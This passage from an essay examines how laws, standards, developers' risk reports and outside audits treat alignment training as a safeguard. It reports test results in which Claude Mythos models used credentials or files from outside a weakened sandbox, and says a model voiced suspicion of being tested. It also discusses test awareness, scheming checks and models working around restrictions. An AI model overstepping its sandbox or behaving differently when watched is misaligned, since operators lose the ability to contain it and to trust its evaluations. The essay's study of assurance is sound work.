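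Interpretability could eventually reduce dependence on what a model writes. Lindsey argues that researchers already need it to catch misbehaviour as it happens and to find its causes. But, like importance sampling, it isn't available to a customer renting a hosted model. Steering is also limited as a test, because the researchers may not have found every signal of test awareness, and suppressing the ones they found may change the model in other ways. A higher failure rate afterwards is therefore hard to attribute entirely to the missing awareness.

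For now, a customer could ask the vendor how much the model's failure rate rises when the vendor suppresses test awareness. A small rise would give some reassurance that the ordinary results hold in use. If the vendor hasn't measured this, the customer should rely more on planted invoices and supplier statements, and keep the payment cap low until it has enough of them.

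## How AI law and AI developers treat alignment training as a safeguard

A vendor has little reason to measure or publish how often its model fails unless somebody requires it, so a customer who asks may get no answer. New AI laws in Europe and the United States allow alignment training as one safeguard among several, and mostly let the developer decide how well it has to work.

### Probabilistic thresholds in the EU AI Act

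The EU AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. An agent that pays suppliers' invoices would probably not qualify. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must manage the system's risks throughout its life. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, also requires the provider to test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose.

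This comes close to writing the third view into law. Suppose a provider builds a recruitment tool on a language model, and one risk is that the tool favours men. The provider could write pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's first name and decide before testing that the tool may score the two differently in at most 1 per cent of pairs. The Act would not require the tool to give both CVs the same score in every pair.

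Article 9 ranks the measures a provider can take, much as ISO 14971 does for medical devices. The provider first reduces risks through design and development as far as technically feasible. It then adds controls for risks it can't eliminate, and gives users information and, where appropriate, training. Alignment training seems to belong to design and development, while a filter that hides applicants' names from the model would be an added control. The remaining risk, both from each hazard and overall, must be "judged to be acceptable".

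The Act doesn't say what probability is acceptable. It also doesn't define "probabilistic threshold", which could mean a maximum failure rate alone or one with a level of confidence attached. A provider that tested 60 pairs and found no differences might say it had met its 1 per cent threshold, but it would need about 300 pairs with no differences to show this with 95 per cent confidence. For most high-risk uses the provider assesses its own compliance, so nobody outside the company might notice the shortfall before the tool goes on sale.

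Article 9 also requires testing to ensure that systems "perform consistently" for their intended purpose. It would be hard to read this as a demand for identical outputs, as a supporter of the second view might, because the article refers to probabilistic thresholds two paragraphs later.

Providers don't have to comply yet. The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU law amending the Act, took effect on 27 July and postponed them (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). They will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the recruitment tool, from 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), and to high-risk systems built into products from 2 August 2028, according to the leasing trade body Leaseurope. A regulator therefore can't reject a provider's threshold under Article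 9 for at least a year.

### The EU code of practice for general-purpose models

The companies that do most alignment training, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, make general-purpose models, which the Act covers separately. Developers of the most capable of these models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including help with biological weapons and loss of human control over AI. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that describes one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed.

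The code's safety and security chapter includes alignment training among its examples of mitigations, though it doesn't use that term. It describes changing a model's behaviour in the interests of safety, such as by fine-tuning it to refuse certain requests. Other examples are filtering the training data, monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, and releasing the model to a few users first. A developer can therefore count alignment training towards meeting its legal duties.

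The code requires mitigations to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as from users who try to trick the model or fine-tune it to remove its refusals. A refusal rate measured on plainly worded requests would not be enough, for the same reason that a filter's average miss rate is a poor guide to how often it will miss a determined fraudster. But the code does not specify how much robustness is sufficient.

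Developers must also define in advance how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable. Their criteria must be measurable and are usually tiers based on what a model can do, though a developer may also base them on how the model tends to behave. When applying the criteria, the developer must leave a safety margin for uncertainty. The margin should allow for errors in the assessment, improvements in the model's abilities after testing, and the chance that somebody gets around the mitigations.

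Suppose a developer sets a limit that its model may give useful help in at most one in 10,000 requests about a dangerous pathogen. It measures a rate of one in 20,000 in tests, which seems to meet the limit. If similar estimates have been wrong by a factor of ten, as some of the forecasts of rare failures were, the true rate could be one in 2,000. With a tenfold margin, the developer would need a measured rate of one in 100,000 or lower. The margin is probably the most useful idea in the code for an auditor, and AS 2201 has nothing comparable. However, the developer chooses both the limit and the margin.

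The code asks developers to also have independent outside evaluators test their models, with exceptions, such as when a developer searches early enough but finds no one qualified. The 2026 amendments did not delay this part of the Act. ComplexDiscovery, a legal technology news site, reported that the Commission's AI Office was still due to take on its full enforcement role on 2 August 2026.

### California and New York

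California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The law concerns catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

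Each of these developers must publish a framework explaining how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what mitigations it applies, and how it uses third parties to assess the risks and mitigations. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. SB 53 doesn't require alignment training or set a standard for it. It also doesn't require an independent audit, so a developer could in principle state that it makes little use of third parties.

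A developer that publishes a framework must follow it, though, and California can seek up to $1 million for a violation. If a developer's framework says it will not release a model that fails more than 1 per cent of a certain test, and the developer then releases one that fails 3 per cent, it has broken the law. SB 53 therefore makes a voluntary tolerance binding, but it also gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because a developer that never states a figure can't break the law in this way.

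New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

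New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of its law, which barred developers from releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Courts would have had to decide how much risk was reasonable, as they do with data security under the GDPR. The amended law, like California's, relies on disclosure instead.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A vendor that can't give a failure rate may instead offer a certificate of compliance with ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The standard requires the organisation to set objectives, assess its AI risks and their effects on people, choose controls, audit itself, and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 possible controls, and the organisation has to justify leaving any out.

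The certificate shows that a certifier examined this management system, within a stated scope, and found that it met the standard. It does not show how often any safeguard fails. Suppose a vendor aims for its model to refuse 90 per cent of fraudulent payment requests, measures the rate every month, and investigates when it falls below 90. The vendor could be certified even though its model would carry out one fraudulent request in ten. A competitor with a much better model could not be certified if it kept no records.

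The certificate still suggests that somebody at the vendor is responsible for the risk and that test results probably exist, so a customer can ask for them. A SOC 2 type 2 report would give the customer more information, but it covers only the controls the vendor included, and few of those concern a model's behaviour.

### How Anthropic argues from alignment

Anthropic has published more detailed arguments than the laws require. In its August 2026 risk report, it assesses the risk from misaligned models through a series of claims. One is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", roughly a hidden and dangerous tendency that affects a model's behaviour in general, is very unlikely. Another is that if a model had such a tendency, other safeguards would be only somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe. So for this threat, Anthropic relies more on its models being well aligned than on its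 other safeguards.

It gives four reasons for thinking that pervasive misalignment is very unlikely:

- Earlier Anthropic models did not turn out to have it.
- Researchers have deliberately designed training processes to produce misaligned models, and what they learned suggests that it is somewhat unlikely to arise unnoticed.
- The particular training that these models received is somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
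- Anthropic's alignment assessment makes it unlikely.

The conclusion is stronger than any of the four reasons alone, which is justified only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose a sceptic starts by giving a model a 50 per cent chance of being misaligned, and the evidence behind each reason is three times as likely if the model is well aligned as if it isn't. Four independent reasons would reduce the probability of misalignment to about 1.2 per cent (1 ÷ 82). If all four shared a weakness and counted as only one, it would be 25 per cent. They could share one, because the record of earlier models and the assessment of current ones both depend partly on tests that a model may recognise as tests.

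Anthropic lists several limitations of its argument, including that models' abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger, which would make the record of earlier models much weaker evidence. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but an auditor could hardly treat that review as independent.

Anthropic relies less on alignment to prevent misuse by customers. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, are the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards around it, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. If Anthropic thought training alone would stop the model from helping hackers, it would have little need for two versions.

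Those safeguards include learned filters. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that in early testing Anthropic's filters blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and that Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. An auditor couldn't confirm this from the drop in blocks, which could mean fewer false alarms or more misses, and so would ask for the filters' miss rate on a fixed set of dangerous requests.

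### What the Mythos 5.2 figures would prove to an auditor

Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour by Mythos 5.2 as low, based partly on tests in a sandbox it had deliberately weakened. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5.

These results are good evidence that Mythos 5.2 behaves better than Mythos 5 in this kind of test. A drop from 39 to 3.1 per cent would be very unlikely to arise by chance even with only 50 scenarios. The comparison with Opus 5.5 shows almost nothing, because Anthropic would need roughly 120,000 scenarios per model to reliably distinguish 3.1 from 3.3 per cent.

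An auditor would want to know how many scenarios were tested and how many were variants of each other. With 1,000 independent scenarios, the 95 per cent confidence interval around the 3.1 per cent failure rate would run from about 2.2 to 4.4 per cent. The auditor would also ask what the model did in each failure, because opening a stray file and using someone's password to enter another system count equally in the failure rate, though the second is much worse.

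The figure is not a failure rate in ordinary use, because Anthropic had weakened the sandbox to give the model an opportunity. It estimates how often the model takes such an opportunity:

incidents a year = tasks a year × share of tasks with an opening × share of openings the model uses

Suppose a company gives its agents 100,000 tasks a year, and a configuration mistake leaves an opening in one task out of 1,000, or 100 openings a year. If 39 per cent of those openings led to incidents, the company should expect 39 incidents a year. At 3.1 per cent, it should expect about three. Alignment training would have reduced the number by more than nine-tenths, but a company that can't tolerate three incidents a year would still need a better sandbox.

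The calculation assumes that the number of openings doesn't depend on the model, which may be wrong for a very capable one. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos Preview's skill in software engineering and cybersecurity made it better at working around restrictions. A newer model might use a smaller share of the openings it finds but find more of them. It might also behave differently in real work than in tests, especially since Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models.

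It is hard to derive a rating of "low" from any of this. In April, Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview "very low", although it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think the errors posed significant safety risks at that model's level of ability, but said that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. An auditor would take this admission seriously, because those processes produce the evidence for the rating.

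By the time Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 came out in September, Anthropic had changed the rating to "low", saying that incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Auditors do something similar when they find deviations and reassess the risk attached to a control. But an outsider can't tell how many more incidents would change the rating again.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews AI developers' safety reports in detail, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's risk ratings in general. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk is low and thinks Anthropic's process usually leads to good decisions. But he calls the ratings "a function of vibes" and, for biological risk, asks what higher score would have crossed the threshold. Under AS 2315, by contrast, an auditor chooses the tolerable rate when planning the sample.

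### OpenAI's framework

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats alignment more explicitly as a safeguard. It lists claims the company could make to show that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm. One is that the model consistently applies human values in new settings. Another is that it follows even vague instructions and won't intentionally cross important security boundaries. Other claims concern human oversight and the design of the surrounding system.

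The framework suggests evidence for such claims but sets no limit on the failure rate. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group considers whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide. OpenAI and Anthropic thus both allow alignment to count as a safeguard and leave people inside the company to judge whether it is adequate. Auditors applying AS 2201 also rely on judgement, but they do not work for the company whose controls they examine.

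### What outside reviewers have been able to check

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has carried out some of the most thorough outside reviews. In 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic provided written answers, interviews and responses to a checklist of assumptions, and METR assessed where the evidence was strong or limited. Gomez, Buick and colleagues note in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) that METR relied mainly on these responses and inspected little of the sensitive evidence directly.

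METR reviewed only the method OpenAI had used to test whether someone could fine-tune its open model gpt-oss-120b to become dangerous. METR could recommend improvements from the documents alone. In audit terms, it assessed design effectiveness, because it did not rerun the tests. Apollo Research, another evaluator, came closer to re-performance. OpenAI gave it access to the private reasoning of two models, o3 and o4-mini, for a limited time and at a limited rate, so that it could look for signs of scheming.

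Some outside reviews have little to do with alignment. In November 2026 METR estimated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and Mowshowitz gives its central figure as about 1.9 times. METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, so an outside reviewer with access to internal data corrected a developer's own assessment. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see.

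Preparing for an outside review can expose problems. While collecting transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic discovered that its first search for cybersecurity incidents was incomplete. Auditors see this in ordinary companies too, where staff often find an unsigned approval while preparing the file the auditor asked for.

### Proposals for internal audit

Occasional, invitation-only reviews are a weak basis for relying on a safeguard all year. Gomez and colleagues, at the non-profit Arcadia Impact, propose that AI developers set up internal audit functions like those in banks. A chief audit executive would report to the board, not to the teams that build the models. The EU code already requires signatories to make someone responsible for giving the board assurance about how the company manages systemic risk.

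Under the proposal, auditors would work at three levels. For the model itself, they would check whether tests reflect its real behaviour, whether filters stop harmful output under attack, and whether alignment training has constrained dangerous capabilities. They would also audit the systems around the model, such as access controls and incident response, and how the company makes release decisions.

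Gomez and colleagues consider model-level audits the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but also the most expensive and the quickest to go out of date. They cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. At that rate, an annual audit of one model's alignment would cover about a third of the year before the model's successor arrived. They suggest auditing fast-changing areas two to four times a year where the stakes justify it, with shorter reviews, lasting six to eight weeks, after an incident.

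Some of the checks they propose would let an auditor investigate questions that a customer can't. An auditor could compare digital fingerprints to confirm that the model on sale is the one that passed the safety tests. The auditor could also read the full records of simulated attacks and check whether the developer fixed the underlying weakness or only trained the model to refuse those particular prompts. Finally, the auditor could look for cases in which the safety framework stopped or changed a release, because a framework that has never done so might have little practical effect.

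### Objections about access, independence and criteria

Auditors need to see sensitive material to do this work, and a leaked copy of a model could be catastrophic. Gomez and colleagues suggest secure rooms with no outside network connection, limits on time and queries, and access only for the auditors who need it. If the developer still refuses access, they say the auditor should give only limited assurance, which is lower than reasonable assurance, and explain what was missing. By that standard, METR's review of the sabotage report would probably count as limited assurance, however skilled the reviewers were. A company deciding whether it can rely on a model, in COSO's sense, would want more than limited assurance.

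Independence is difficult because few people understand both auditing and alignment, and many of those who do already work for the developers. An auditor who helped design a model's training last year should not test it this year, so the proposal includes cooling-off periods. Outsiders look more independent, but they know less about the company's systems and may hope to sell it other services. The proposal's preferred arrangement is for an internal head of audit to bring in outside specialists, but the developer still chooses them. Outside testing is also optional in practice. Anthropic, for example, released Mythos 5.1 without sending it to UK AISI.

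Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring audits and letting someone other than the developer appoint the auditor. Financial auditing is only partly a model for this. Listed companies also choose and pay their auditors, but a public body inspects the auditors' work and can punish them. Nobody yet oversees reviewers of AI models in this way.

The hardest objection is that an auditor can't give an opinion on whether a safeguard is good enough without criteria for "good enough". Gomez and colleagues suggest that auditors compare release decisions with the company's statement of how much risk it will accept. Their example of such a statement includes "zero tolerance" for helping anyone make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. But they also point out that refusals and filters miss a measurable share of harmful requests. A developer with that policy would breach it at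 the first successful attack. Its auditor would then have to report a failure every year or treat "zero" as some small rate the company has never written down.
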